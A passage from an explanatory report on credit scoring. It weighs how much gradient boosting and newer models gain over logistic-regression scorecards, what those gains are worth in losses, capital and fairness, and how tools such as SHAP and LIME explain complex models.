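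The AUC gains in the two large credit bureau studies are similar, at 0.015 over a WoE regression in Poland and 0.018 over logistic regression in the United States. The American baseline seems reasonably strong, since a commercial credit score alone had nearly the same AUC (0.866).

At Nykredit, XGBoost beat logistic regression by only 0.003. Brunholm and colleagues don't report a significance test for that difference, but they did test a third model's 0.005 lead over XGBoost, which was not statistically significant. Their test statistic implies a margin of error of about ±0.005, even with a sample of 177,338 borrowers.

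### Why the results differ

#### Plain regressions and real scorecards

The Polish study shows most clearly how much the choice of baseline matters, because Biecek and colleagues gave every model the same 63 variables. On later loans, gradient boosting beat plain logistic regression by 0.035. Replacing the raw numbers with WoE values, as a scorecard builder would, closed more than half the gap.

The two regressions tied on loans from the same period as the training data, and WoE did better only on later loans. This is possibly because a plain regression extends its straight line to new extreme values, while a scorecard gives every value in the top range the same points.

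Baesens and colleagues gave their logistic regression standardised numbers without dividing them into ranges. A scorecard builder would divide them, and would probably recover part of CatBoost's lead of 0.035 and TabPFN-3's lead of 0.050. These figures compare complex models with a quick regression, which is useful to a lender that has no scorecard yet. A bank with a mature scorecard should expect a smaller gain.

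#### Sample size and rare defaults

Boosted models need enough defaults to learn from. Baesens and colleagues cut nine of their larger datasets down to various sizes and retrained the models. With 750 borrowers, CatBoost's average AUC was 0.677 and logistic regression's was 0.673, so boosting's lead had almost disappeared. TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. With 30,000 borrowers, CatBoost reached 0.754 and TabPFN-3 reached 0.763.

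They also removed defaulters from six large datasets step by step. At a default rate of 15%, CatBoost led logistic regression by 0.054. At 0.25%, CatBoost was 0.006 behind logistic regression, while TabPFN-3 still led it by 0.029. In the smallest dataset, a rate of 0.25% would leave only about 60 defaulters among more than 23,000 borrowers, for both training and testing. Each split in CatBoost's trees divides the defaulters further, whereas a regression uses all those in the training data to estimate every coefficient.

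This experiment creates rare defaults artificially. A portfolio with a naturally low default rate, such as loans to large companies, may behave differently.

#### The number and kind of characteristics

Boosting gains most from interactions between characteristics. The 50 inputs to Nykredit's XGBoost model were all averages, over different periods, of five measures such as available funds and overdraft use. Those measures were calculated from each account's type, balance and credit limit. A logistic regression with only three of the 50 inputs did nearly as well. Zhao and Cochran, by contrast, used a large number of variables in their machine learning models to maximise accuracy.

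How researchers choose variables can also favour one type of model. Biecek and colleagues started with 1,729 variables and used XGBoost to pick 81, which may have helped the tree models. They then dropped every variable whose individual KS was below 10 points. This may have hurt the tree models, because it removes variables that matter only in combination with others.

When a dataset had more than 99 features, Baesens and colleagues compressed the features into at most 99 weighted mixtures of the originals. This affected three of the 14 datasets, including one with 2,986 variables. The compression could understate the value of boosting on wide datasets, because a tree can no longer split at, say, 30% utilisation once utilisation is spread across many mixtures.

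#### Random and chronological splits

A random split tests a model on loans from the same months as the training data. A lender has to use its model on loans it hasn't made yet, so a chronological split is closer to real use. Biecek and colleagues did both:

| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, last three months |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.835 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.84 | 0.835 |
| Logistic regression on WoE values | 0.825 | 0.82 |
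| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.805 |
| Plain logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.80 |

A lender who saw only the first column would choose the random forest and expect it to lead the WoE regression by 0.055. On later loans, it led by 0.015. The forest had a perfect Gini of 1 on its training data, which Biecek and colleagues attribute to excessively deep trees.

That alone doesn't explain why it also did so well on other loans from the same period. If some borrowers appear more than once in the data, a random split could put one of their records in the training set and another in the test set, and deep trees would match the two. The paper doesn't examine this.

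Zhao and Cochran's test on held-back months falls between these two kinds of test. They did not train the models on those months, but some of the months may come before months in the training data. Because of the pandemic, they had no comparable later period to test on.

#### Tuning effort

A boosted model's settings can matter as much as the choice between boosting and regression. Baesens and colleagues automatically tuned each conventional method for 20 rounds on each training set. CatBoost averaged 0.750, but XGBoost averaged 0.725, 0.011 above logistic regression. In Poland, XGBoost did worse on later loans than the WoE regression, while another version of gradient boosting did better. XGBoost took about 12 seconds to train and the other version took 30 minutes, so the two models may have differed a lot in size.

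Some researchers compare models without tuning them, so their results depend partly on how well the software's default settings suit the data. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which uses bank statements to score small businesses in Malaysia, relies on default settings for logistic regression, random forests and boosting in its main comparison.

#### Training only on accepted applicants

The missing outcomes of rejected applicants can also distort comparisons. Suppose the lender in the worked scorecard had always refused applicants with utilisation above 80%. Its data would then contain 8,000 goods and 700 bads, and the AUC of utilisation would be 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full set of 10,000 borrowers. The AUC is lower because the lender has already screened out the people whose risk was easiest to identify from utilisation, not because utilisation has become less informative.

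A new model that relies on other characteristics would lose less accuracy from this screening, so its lead over the old scorecard would look larger among accepted borrowers than among all applicants.

Trees and plain regressions also differ in how they score applicants unlike any in the training data. A tree gives an applicant with 95% utilisation the same value as the most similar borrowers in that data, while a plain regression extends its trend. Lenders can't tell from the accepted loans which estimate is closer to the truth.

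### Hand's argument that progress is an illusion

David Hand, a statistician known for his work on credit models, raised many of these problems in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He argued that simple methods typically perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that uncertainties left out of the usual comparisons may outweigh the small difference that remains.

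Three of those uncertainties are especially relevant to lending. The population of borrowers changes between the time a lender collects its data and the time it uses the model. The labels are uncertain because someone had to choose a definition of default and could have chosen another. And researchers are rarely equally skilled with all the methods they compare.

Other statisticians replied in the same journal. Friedman, who had introduced gradient boosting five years earlier, agreed in *Comment* (2006) that people often oversell new methods but said that this doesn't rule out important progress. Stine, in a separate *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer more examples of complex models failing.

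In *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, Holte (2006) gave more evidence that extra complexity brings diminishing returns, but he also identified an exception to Hand's argument. Researchers can compare models even when they don't know the future default rate or the cost of each kind of mistake. If one model performs better under all plausible conditions, uncertainty about those conditions is no reason to dismiss its advantage.

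In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that there had been substantial advances but doubted that they were as great in practice as people often claimed. Friedman had cited a program for reading zip codes as one success, and Hand pointed out that this task probably changes little over time. Borrowers and lending policies change much more.

Hand's claim about simple methods has held up well. Random guessing scores 0.5, and logistic regression achieved 99% of XGBoost's improvement over that score at Nykredit and 95% in the FinRegLab data. By the same measure, the WoE regression achieved about 95% of gradient boosting's improvement in Poland, and a plain regression achieved 86% of CatBoost's in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues.

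The later evidence on changing populations supports him less. If complex models mainly learned details that soon went out of date, they should lose their lead on later loans. The Polish random forest did lose most of its lead, but gradient boosting kept its whole lead over the WoE regression, and the plain regression deteriorated more than either.

XGBoost's small lead at Nykredit fell only from 0.004 to 0.003 in a later sample that runs to 2024, even though the training data ended in 2019. Braithwaite and colleagues found that nuFormer's lead over Nubank's boosted model remained consistent over the six months after the training period.

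If 10% of the borrowers recorded as defaulters are really good borrowers, mislabelled at random, a model will rank them as riskier than other good borrowers half the time. Its measured AUC is then 0.9 × the true AUC + 0.1 × 0.5, so one model's true AUC lead of 0.020 over another would be measured as 0.018. Random errors like these shrink the lead a little but don't reverse it.

Differences in how default is defined are harder to dismiss. Nubank counts a borrower as a defaulter if a payment is 65 days late after six months, while Nykredit looks 12 months ahead and includes bankruptcy and distressed restructuring as well as payments 90 days overdue. A model could predict one of these outcomes better without predicting the other better. A lender would have to retest its models under each definition to find out whether that is the case.

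Unequal expertise is still a serious objection, because few researchers build their baseline as carefully as a bank builds its scorecard. But it doesn't explain every gain. TabPFN-3 ran with its default settings and still beat methods that had 20 rounds of tuning. Nubank's baseline was the boosted model it used in production, so the bank had a strong interest in making it good.

### New algorithms and new data

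A lender can try to improve its predictions by changing its algorithm, its data or both, but if it changes both at once, it can't tell which change helped. Zhao and Cochran separated the two effects by building models with all four combinations of two algorithms and two sets of data. The new data was cash-flow information from bank accounts, which shows income, reserves and spending that credit reports leave out.

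| | Credit bureau data | Bureau and cash-flow data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8653 | 0.8682 |
| XGBoost | 0.8831 | 0.8854 |

Switching from the regression to XGBoost without the new data raised the AUC by 0.018, about six times as much as adding the data to the regression (0.003). Making both changes raised it by 0.020, nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the new data also improved XGBoost slightly.

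The gain from a new algorithm was smaller when the credit information was a single commercial score. The score alone had an AUC of 0.8662. Adding cash-flow data in a logistic regression raised the AUC by 0.004, and using XGBoost on the same data raised it by only another 0.002. This is probably because the algorithm can't look for interactions within a credit file that has been reduced to one number. A small lender that buys scores instead of full credit files would probably gain much less from a new algorithm.

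The sample probably understates the value of cash-flow data. It includes few people with little or no credit history, for whom bank account data could add the most, and it leans towards people with higher incomes and good scores. Zhao and Cochran believe the cash-flow results would have been stronger with more people who lack a credit history, but their data can't confirm this.

At Nykredit, better data helped more than a better algorithm. Brunholm and colleagues kept a form of logistic regression but replaced the month-end averages with balances from every banking day. Each characteristic becomes a path over time, X(t), instead of a single number, and its coefficient becomes a curve, β(t):

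ln (odds of default) = a + ∫ β(t) X(t) dt

The integral adds up the whole path, weighting each day separately. Brunholm and colleagues make borrowers comparable by measuring time in banking days, so that the last banking day of the month, when salaries usually arrive, falls at the same point for everyone.

The fitted curve for available funds has a large negative weight on the most recent days and a positive weight at the start of the three-month window. More money now therefore lowers the predicted risk. If two people have the same amount today, the one whose funds have been falling gets a higher predicted probability of default.

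On later borrowers, this model reached an AUC of 0.890, 0.008 above the ordinary logistic regression. Brunholm and colleagues then checked whether the improvement came from the daily data or from the new form of the model. On the original test set, the model scored 0.900 with daily data and 0.892 with month-end values only, while the ordinary regression scored 0.890. The daily data therefore accounted for 0.008 of the 0.010 improvement.

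The study shows that some of the apparent advantage of complex models can come from crude summaries of the data, and that a lender can recover it while keeping a linear model. It doesn't show that the regression is better than XGBoost, because XGBoost received only the monthly averages. A boosted model with inputs built from daily balances might have moved ahead again.

Nubank's experience falls between the two. Its earlier improvements came from new data sources, while nuFormer's came from fuller use of transaction data Nubank already held. Nubank describes the 1.25% as about three times the gain of a typical successful upgrade, so a typical upgrade adds roughly 0.003 to AUC. The same approach produced gains of 1.81% for credit default in a second market and 2.23% on a separate lending task.

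The gain seems to depend partly on scale. In smaller trials, a version of the network with 24 million parameters gained 0.37%, and one with 330 million gained 0.62%. Both improved with more training data and with longer transaction histories. A lender with a few thousand loans can't assume it would get the same benefit from its transaction records.

### The range the evidence supports

The evidence supports a gain of roughly 0.003 to 0.02 in AUC when a lender with a well-built scorecard switches to gradient boosting on the same data. The Polish result of 0.015 matches that situation most closely, because the study used a WoE baseline and tested on later loans. The lower end applies when the model has only a few closely related characteristics, as at Nykredit. When defaults are very rare, boosting may do no better than the scorecard, or even worse.

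Gains at the upper end of the range require thousands of defaults, credit files with many separate characteristics, and a scorecard that doesn't already include the important interactions. The boosted model must also be well tuned, since a poorly tuned one can be less accurate than the scorecard.

A lender whose current model is a plain regression on raw numbers can realistically gain 0.03 to 0.06, but could get part of that improvement by building a better scorecard. Pretrained models, mostly on smaller datasets, and transaction models, at a bank with more than 100 million customers, have added another 0.01 to 0.015 over boosting. Adding these figures to the gain from boosting would be unreliable because they come from different borrowers and baselines.

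## What the gain is worth to lenders and borrowers

Suppose a lender approves 70,000 of its 100,000 applicants each year, and 3.0% of those approved, or 2,100, default. With a better model, the lender approves a slightly different 70,000, and the default rate falls to 2.8%, or 1,960 defaults. If the lender loses €5,000 on each default, avoiding these 140 defaults would save it €700,000 a year.

An improvement of this size is realistic. If 6% of all applicants would default, and the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, the old model has an AUC of about 0.755 and the new one about 0.770. That difference of 0.015 matches gradient boosting's gain over the WoE regression in the Polish study.

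The lender could instead use the better ranking to approve more people. If the next applicants in line default at a rate of 8%, it can approve 2,800 of them before its overall default rate returns to 3.0% (2,184 defaults on 72,800 loans). Whether these extra loans are profitable depends on how much each good loan earns. At €500, they bring in €1.29 million and lose €1.12 million to defaults, a profit of about €168,000. At €400, they lose about €90,000 overall, and the lender does better to stay at 70,000 loans.

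With existing customers, the value comes from cutting credit limits before a default. Fraisse and Laporte (2021), in *Return on Investment on AI*, adapt a formula from Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010) that compares a model with perfect foresight:

value added = [defaulters caught − false alarms × margin × balance now ÷ (balance at default − balance now)] ÷ all defaulters

Suppose 1,000 card customers are going to default, and a model flags 600 of them along with 2,000 good customers. Everyone owes €4,000 now, defaulters would owe €10,000 by the time they default, and the profit margin is 5%. Cutting the flagged customers' credit limits saves €3.6 million on the defaulters and gives up €0.4 million in margin on the good customers. The net saving of €3.2 million is 53% of the €6 million that a perfect forecast would save. Fraisse and Laporte note that banks can't cut companies' credit lines as easily.

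### Why AUC doesn't settle the value

Two models with the same AUC can be worth very different amounts. In the worked scorecard, the lender accepts only borrowers with utilisation under 30% and earns $360,000. Suppose a new model splits that group into halves with default rates of 2.0% and 5.7%. The AUC rises by 0.014, but the lender still accepts both halves, so its decisions and profit don't change.

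Another model might split the middle range instead, into 1,667 borrowers with a default rate of 10.0% and 1,833 with a rate of 18.2%. The AUC again rises by 0.014, but this time the ranking improves around the cut-off, the only place where it matters for accept-or-refuse decisions. The safer group's default rate is now below the break-even rate of 12.5%, so accepting that group adds about $33,000.

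A lender that prices by risk can also profit from the first model by offering the safest borrowers a lower rate before a competitor does, provided the model's PDs are calibrated. If the model predicts a PD of 3% for borrowers who default at a rate of 4%, the lender undercharges each of them by €50. The AUC does not measure this error, which over 70,000 loans comes to €3.5 million, five times the gain from better ranking.

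### Savings in bank capital

Banks that use internal models to set their capital can also benefit by holding less of it. *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021) estimates that XGBoost would reduce a bank's required capital by 12.4% to 17%, depending on the type of loan, compared with Lasso, a logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak variables.

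The researchers trained the models on about 60,000 of nearly 75,000 loans from a major Spanish bank and predicted the probability of default for the rest. They sorted the predictions into 50 equal buckets, then merged buckets until the borrowers in each had similar risk and the buckets differed clearly from one another, as a bank supervisor would require. This left eight buckets for XGBoost and six for Lasso. They then applied the Basel capital formula to each bucket.

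The saving arises because required capital rises with PD, but more and more slowly. For a corporate loan with a maturity of 2.5 years and a 45% loss in default, the formula requires about €8.45 of capital per €100 lent at a PD of 1.5%. Lasso bunched many of its predictions roughly there. Suppose a better model assigns half of these borrowers a PD of 0.5% and the other half a PD of 2.5%. The bank then needs €5.57 per €100 lent to the first half and €9.77 per €100 lent to the second. The average is €7.67, or 9% less capital for the same loans and the same expected number of defaults.

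If a portfolio requires €100 million of capital, the estimate implies that the bank could release €12.4 million to €17 million. The released capital isn't itself profit, but replacing it with debt would save the bank about €1.0 million to €1.4 million a year if equity costs eight percentage points a year more than debt.

Alonso and Carbó also varied the sample size and the number of features, and showed that part of XGBoost's advantage comes from the algorithm and not from having more data. But the capital estimate comes from one bank, uses Lasso instead of the bank's own model as the baseline, and assumes that the supervisor approves XGBoost. The journal version, *Can machine learning models save capital for banks?* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2022), has the same range, and *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* still cited it in 2025.

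Fraisse and Laporte got much less consistent results for corporate loans at the six largest banking groups lending to firms in France. They used confidential validation reports to build a baseline resembling the banks' own logistic regressions. They trained the models on data from 2009 to 2014, tested them on data from 2015, and added a safety margin to the probabilities of default (PDs). They then calculated risk-weighted assets as a percentage of lending. Banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets.

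| Model | Average AUC, 2015 | Average change in risk-weighted assets (percentage points of lending) | Range across the six banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic baseline | 0.83 | – | – |
| Gradient boosting | 0.86 | +18 | −2 to +41 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.85 | −2 | −14 to +14 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.86 | 0 | −27 to +17 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | −5 | −34 to +13 |

Gradient boosting and the three-layer network had the same average AUC, but boosting would have required far more capital. On average, the banks would have needed more capital with boosting than under the standard rules for banks without an internal model. Boosting did even worse with plain average default rates (+24 points), so the safety margin doesn't explain the result.

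Fraisse and Laporte emphasise that neural networks reduced risk-weighted assets by 2 to 27 points. On €1 billion of lending, a 27-point reduction lowers capital by €21.6 million. But this range uses the best of three networks at each bank. No single network changed the average across banks by more than two points. The random forest reduced capital more, but its AUC fell from 0.97 in training to 0.87 in 2015. Under the European Central Bank's inspection guide, a fall of more than five points is a warning sign, and Fraisse and Laporte concluded that the forest failed the compliance tests.

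The French and Spanish papers report opposite results for boosting, and neither explains why. A bank therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will lower its capital requirement. A bank that tries several models and keeps the one with the lowest requirement may be choosing the one that understates risk the most. Its shareholders would benefit, while depositors and taxpayers would bear part of the added risk.

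### Which borrowers gain and lose

A more flexible model spreads its predictions more widely around the same average, so some borrowers look safer than before and others look riskier. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) used data on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to examine which borrowers fall into each group. They defined default as a payment at least 90 days late within three years of the loan.

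Fuster and colleagues' baseline was a logistic regression with income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio divided into ranges, much like a scorecard. On held-back loans, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.863 for a random forest. Neither model used race. They then simulated a competitive market in which lenders charge each applicant the rate at which they break even, and refuse anyone for whom no such rate exists. The table gives interest rates in percentage points above or below the market average.

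| Group | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, random forest | Average rate, logistic regression | Average rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Approvals rose in every group, and most for Black applicants. But the average interest rate rose for Black and Hispanic borrowers and fell for the others, which widened the gap between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 mortgage, the average Black borrower would pay about $76 a year more than under the logistic regression.

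Much of that increase probably comes from the newly approved Black and Hispanic borrowers, who paid about one percentage point above the market average. For Black and Hispanic borrowers whom both models approved, the average rate rose by only about 0.01 percentage points. Rates also became more spread out within every group, especially among Black borrowers, so some individuals' rates rose or fell by more than these small average changes.

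One worry is that a flexible model could be picking up an applicant's race from other characteristics. The random forest predicted whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic slightly better than the regression (an AUC of 0.753 against 0.749). However, when Fuster and colleagues added race to the models, it accounted for only about a tenth of the improvement in default prediction. Most of the improvement came from fitting curves and interactions. All these results come from a simulated market, built on mortgages that lenders had already granted, so they don't show what happened when real lenders changed models.

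The main problem for people with short or sparse credit records, known as thin files, is missing information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores are less precise for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimate that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gap in approval rates.

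The researchers' data covered 50 million people, according to a summary by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. They estimated whether rejected mortgage applicants would have defaulted by looking at how those applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. If thin files, which contain little credit history, are the cause, a new algorithm using the same files can fix only a small part of the problem.

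Complex models may also be hardest to explain for the people with the least data. Kanziga and colleagues built a model that adds a boosted correction to a scorecard, and called a prediction opaque when the correction made up more than 30% of the combined size of the two parts. In data from four East African countries, the share of predictions that were opaque was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with at most primary education than for those with more.

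The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, so this is indirect evidence about lending. The measure may also exaggerate the gaps. When the scorecard's probability is low, even a small correction makes up a large share of the total, and rural and less educated people are probably less likely to have accounts.

#### Lenders' own claims

Lenders have reported much larger benefits. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results supplied by Upstart, an online lender. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower.

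Upstart sells its model to banks, so it has an interest in a favourable comparison. The traditional model was hypothetical and used ordinary application and credit-file data without machine learning. Upstart's model also used additional data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. It also doesn't establish that 27% more people could get a loan, because another lender might have approved some of the applicants the hypothetical model refused.

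### What opacity costs

A lender has to weigh these gains against the costs of using a model that is hard to interpret. Researchers have measured these costs much less well than the gains.

The cost of delay is the easiest to estimate. In a 2022 note, France's central bank, the Banque de France, says that banks update some machine learning models frequently, while the rules for capital models require the supervisor's approval before any change. Each month of delay costs the lender in the opening example about €58,000 in lost savings. The note doesn't give typical waiting times for complex models, so the total cost is unknown.

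Fraisse and Laporte argue that a lack of explainability doesn't hinder supervisory approval, because the concerns in the validation reports they read were mostly about accuracy and stability. But those reports covered traditional models, most of which supervisors had approved by 2008, so they offer little evidence of how a supervisor would treat a neural network. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* disagrees with Fraisse and Laporte, arguing that a lack of transparency limits the use of complex models in regulated settings.

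Validation also takes more work. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022), in *Machine learning in credit risk*, propose a framework that supervisors can use to weigh a model's predictive gains against the difficulty of evaluating it. The framework uses proxies such as computing time and the stability of predictions, and produces a risk score instead of an amount in euros.

Validation costs don't shrink in proportion to the number of loans. A gain of €700,000 could pay for several extra validators, but a lender with 7,000 loans instead of 70,000 would gain only €70,000, which might not cover one salary. The same model could therefore be worth using at a large bank but not at a small one.

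None of these studies estimates lenders' legal exposure, which is hard to quantify because it depends on rare events, such as a court finding that a lender gave thousands of applicants the wrong reasons for refusing them.

Slower error detection could be the largest cost of using an opaque model. If the lender in the example underestimates its PDs by one percentage point, it undercharges by about €290,000 a month, which would cancel a full year's gain from better ranking in about ten weeks. A scorecard can be wrong by just as much, so the cost of opacity is only what the lender loses during the extra time it takes to find the error. None of these studies measured that extra time.

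## Explaining a complex model after it is built

A lender can explain a boosted model with a separate method, which leaves the model's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. But the explanation may be wrong or unstable, and lenders usually have no correct explanation to compare it with.

Four methods are especially common. Permutation importance and partial dependence describe how a model behaves across all borrowers, while LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions.

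### Describing the whole model

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. An analyst shuffles that feature's column, so that each borrower gets someone else's value, and recalculates the AUC:

importance = AUC with the real values − AUC with the shuffled values

In the four-group example, the default rate is 2% for borrowers with low utilisation and a long file, 10% for those with only high utilisation or only a short file, and 12% for those with both. A model that predicts these rates correctly has an AUC of 0.62. Shuffling utilisation lowers the AUC to 0.56, and this drop of 0.06 is the importance of utilisation. File length has the same importance. Like XGBoost's own feature rankings, these figures don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

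Partial dependence shows the direction of a feature's effect on the prediction. Friedman introduced it in the same paper as gradient boosting. The analyst gives every borrower the same value of one feature, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the predictions. If the average prediction is 11% when every borrower has high utilisation and 6% when every borrower has low utilisation, high utilisation adds five percentage points on average compared with low utilisation.

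That average hides the interaction, since high utilisation adds eight points for people with long files but only two for people with short ones. Analysts can see the difference by drawing a separate curve for each borrower. If the curves aren't parallel, the average curve describes some borrowers badly.

### Explaining one prediction with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses the coefficients of a linear regression to explain a complex model's output for one borrower. It creates altered copies of the borrower's data, runs them through the complex model, and fits the regression to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

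LIME's explanation depends on how quickly the weights fall as variations differ more from the original. Suppose the variations for the borrower with high utilisation and a short file are the four combinations of the two features. If all four count equally, LIME attributes five percentage points to high utilisation. If the weight halves for each feature that differs from the original, it attributes four points, and if the weight falls very steeply, it attributes two.

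Another drawback, as Bücker and colleagues point out, is that LIME's contributions don't add up to the model's prediction. With the halved weights, the fitted line predicts 12.7% for this borrower, while the model predicts 12%.

### Dividing a prediction with SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) avoids that mismatch. It uses the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between one borrower's prediction and the average prediction. The result depends on the baseline, which in this example is the average of all four groups, 8.5%.

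The contribution of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the features in S. The factorials in the bracket give every order of adding the features equal weight.

With no information about the borrower, the prediction is 8.5%. Knowing only that utilisation is high gives 11%, the average of 10% and 12%, and knowing only that the file is short also gives 11%. Knowing both gives 12%. High utilisation therefore adds 2.5 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second:

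φ(utilisation) = ½ × (11 − 8.5) + ½ × (12 − 11) = 1.75

File length also gets 1.75 points, and 8.5 + 1.75 + 1.75 makes 12. The same calculation for each group gives:

| Borrower | Predicted PD | Utilisation (points) | File length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long file | 2% | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| High utilisation, long file | 10% | +3.25 | −1.75 |
| Low utilisation, short file | 10% | −1.75 | +3.25 |
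| High utilisation, short file | 12% | +1.75 | +1.75 |

Unlike partial dependence, SHAP gives high utilisation different values for borrowers with long and short credit files. But the value isn't how much the PD would fall if the borrower paid off the debt. For a borrower with a long file, for example, high utilisation contributes 3.25 points to the prediction, but switching to low utilisation would lower the prediction by eight points.

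#### TreeSHAP

Two features can come in only two orders, but the number of sets of features doubles with each extra feature. A model with 652 features, such as one Stanford researchers built for the evaluation described below, has more than 10¹⁹⁶ sets, too many for any computer to go through.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, uses the structure of trees to compute Shapley values. A boosted model's prediction is the sum of its trees' outputs, so the algorithm can compute Shapley values for each tree separately and add them. Within a tree, only the features on the path to a leaf matter. When a feature is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training borrowers who went each way. As it moves down the tree, it keeps a running total for all possible sets of known features instead of listing them one by one.

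The number of steps TreeSHAP needs per borrower grows roughly with the number of trees × leaves per tree × depth². For 300 trees with eight leaves each and a depth of three, that is about 21,600 steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second. The outputs of boosted trees add up in log-odds, so TreeSHAP normally divides the prediction among the model's inputs in log-odds instead of percentage points.

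*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that LIME is slower than TreeSHAP when a lender has many applicants' scores to explain, because LIME has to sample data and fit a new regression for each explanation.

### Comparing the explanations with a scorecard

Bücker and colleagues organised these tools into a framework for credit scoring. A lender first lists everyone who needs to understand the model, such as developers, auditors, regulators and customers. It then works out when each of them is involved and what they need to know before picking a tool. For the whole model, the analysis starts with accuracy, followed by permutation importance and then partial dependence. For one applicant, it starts with the accuracy of the prediction, followed by the contribution of each feature and then "what if" curves.

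They tried the framework on the same FICO home equity data as their scorecard, training the models on 7,844 applicants and testing them on the other 2,615. The challengers included boosted trees, random forests, a support vector machine and two automated modelling systems. A logistic regression with smooth curves for 13 of the variables performed best, and even the complex models had only a slight advantage over the scorecard.

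The most important feature in a boosted model with 10,000 trees was an external risk estimate supplied with the data. Shuffling its values reduced the AUC from about 0.75 to just under 0.72. In the scorecard, anyone can read from the table that the same feature is worth −11 points in its lowest range and 14 in its highest. Partial dependence curves showed that the scorecard, the support vector machine and the smooth regression all treated a better estimate as lower risk throughout, but the boosted model's curve changed direction at the edges.

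Bücker and colleagues explained individual applicants' scores with iBreakDown, which adds features one at a time. In the four-group example, it would give high utilisation 2.5 points and the short file 1 point, or the reverse, depending on the order. Averaging over different orders approximates SHAP, and large differences between the orders show that features interact.

The case study shows that each way of reading a scorecard has a counterpart for complex models. It gives weaker evidence that the two are comparably interpretable, because the researchers didn't test whether auditors or applicants understood the results. The scorecard was also nearly as accurate, so a lender with this data would gain little by switching. This fits computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models.

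### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports updated results from the most thorough public test of these tools on credit data, which began as a 2022 study by FinRegLab and two Stanford researchers. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also tested their own versions of LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. They published the companies' results without identifying which company produced which. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures funded the work.

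The data covered Americans who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted serious card delinquency, a charge-off or bankruptcy within 24 months, and about 15% of the people with a known outcome defaulted. The researchers built four models:

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
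| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

XGBoost had almost 15 times as many features as the regression, so its lead of 0.051 isn't a fair measure of the algorithm's value. Some companies also supplied their own models, which had AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871.

#### Finding the features that matter

The first task was to name the four features that contributed most to each refusal, for 3,000 applicants with a predicted probability of default above 10%. Nobody knew the correct answers, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests of fidelity. Fidelity is how reliably a tool identifies features that matter to the prediction.

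In one test, the researchers found another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four features the tool had identified. If those features explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the other applicant too. In the second test, they changed the four features in the refused person's favour and measured how far the predicted PD fell. In both tests, they compared the tools' features with four chosen at random.

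| Method | Similar applicants approved: complex models | Similar applicants approved: logistic regression | Change in PD (points): complex models | Change in PD (points): logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 9% | −4 | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 | −12 |
| Random features | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 |

For complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, which was hardly better than chance. LIME fits a straight line, which suits logistic regression much better, and it beat SHAP on the second test for that type of model.

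Small differences in how tools used SHAP also mattered. Some tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so their lists could include features that had helped the applicant. With one of these tools, the complex models approved 24% of the similar applicants.

A tool could pass the test with similar applicants by naming features that are generally associated with high risk, even if the model hardly used them. The second test guards against this, because changing an unused feature wouldn't affect the prediction. SHAP's success on both tests is therefore more convincing than either result alone.

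In the complex models, changing the four features SHAP identified brought only 13% of refused applicants below the approval threshold. These models use hundreds of overlapping features, so any four account for only a small part of a prediction.

#### Agreement between tools

Two tools often gave different features for the same applicant and model. With the logistic regression, pairs of SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 features out of four. With the complex models, pairs that used the largest positive values shared 1.8, and pairs of LIME tools shared only 0.3.

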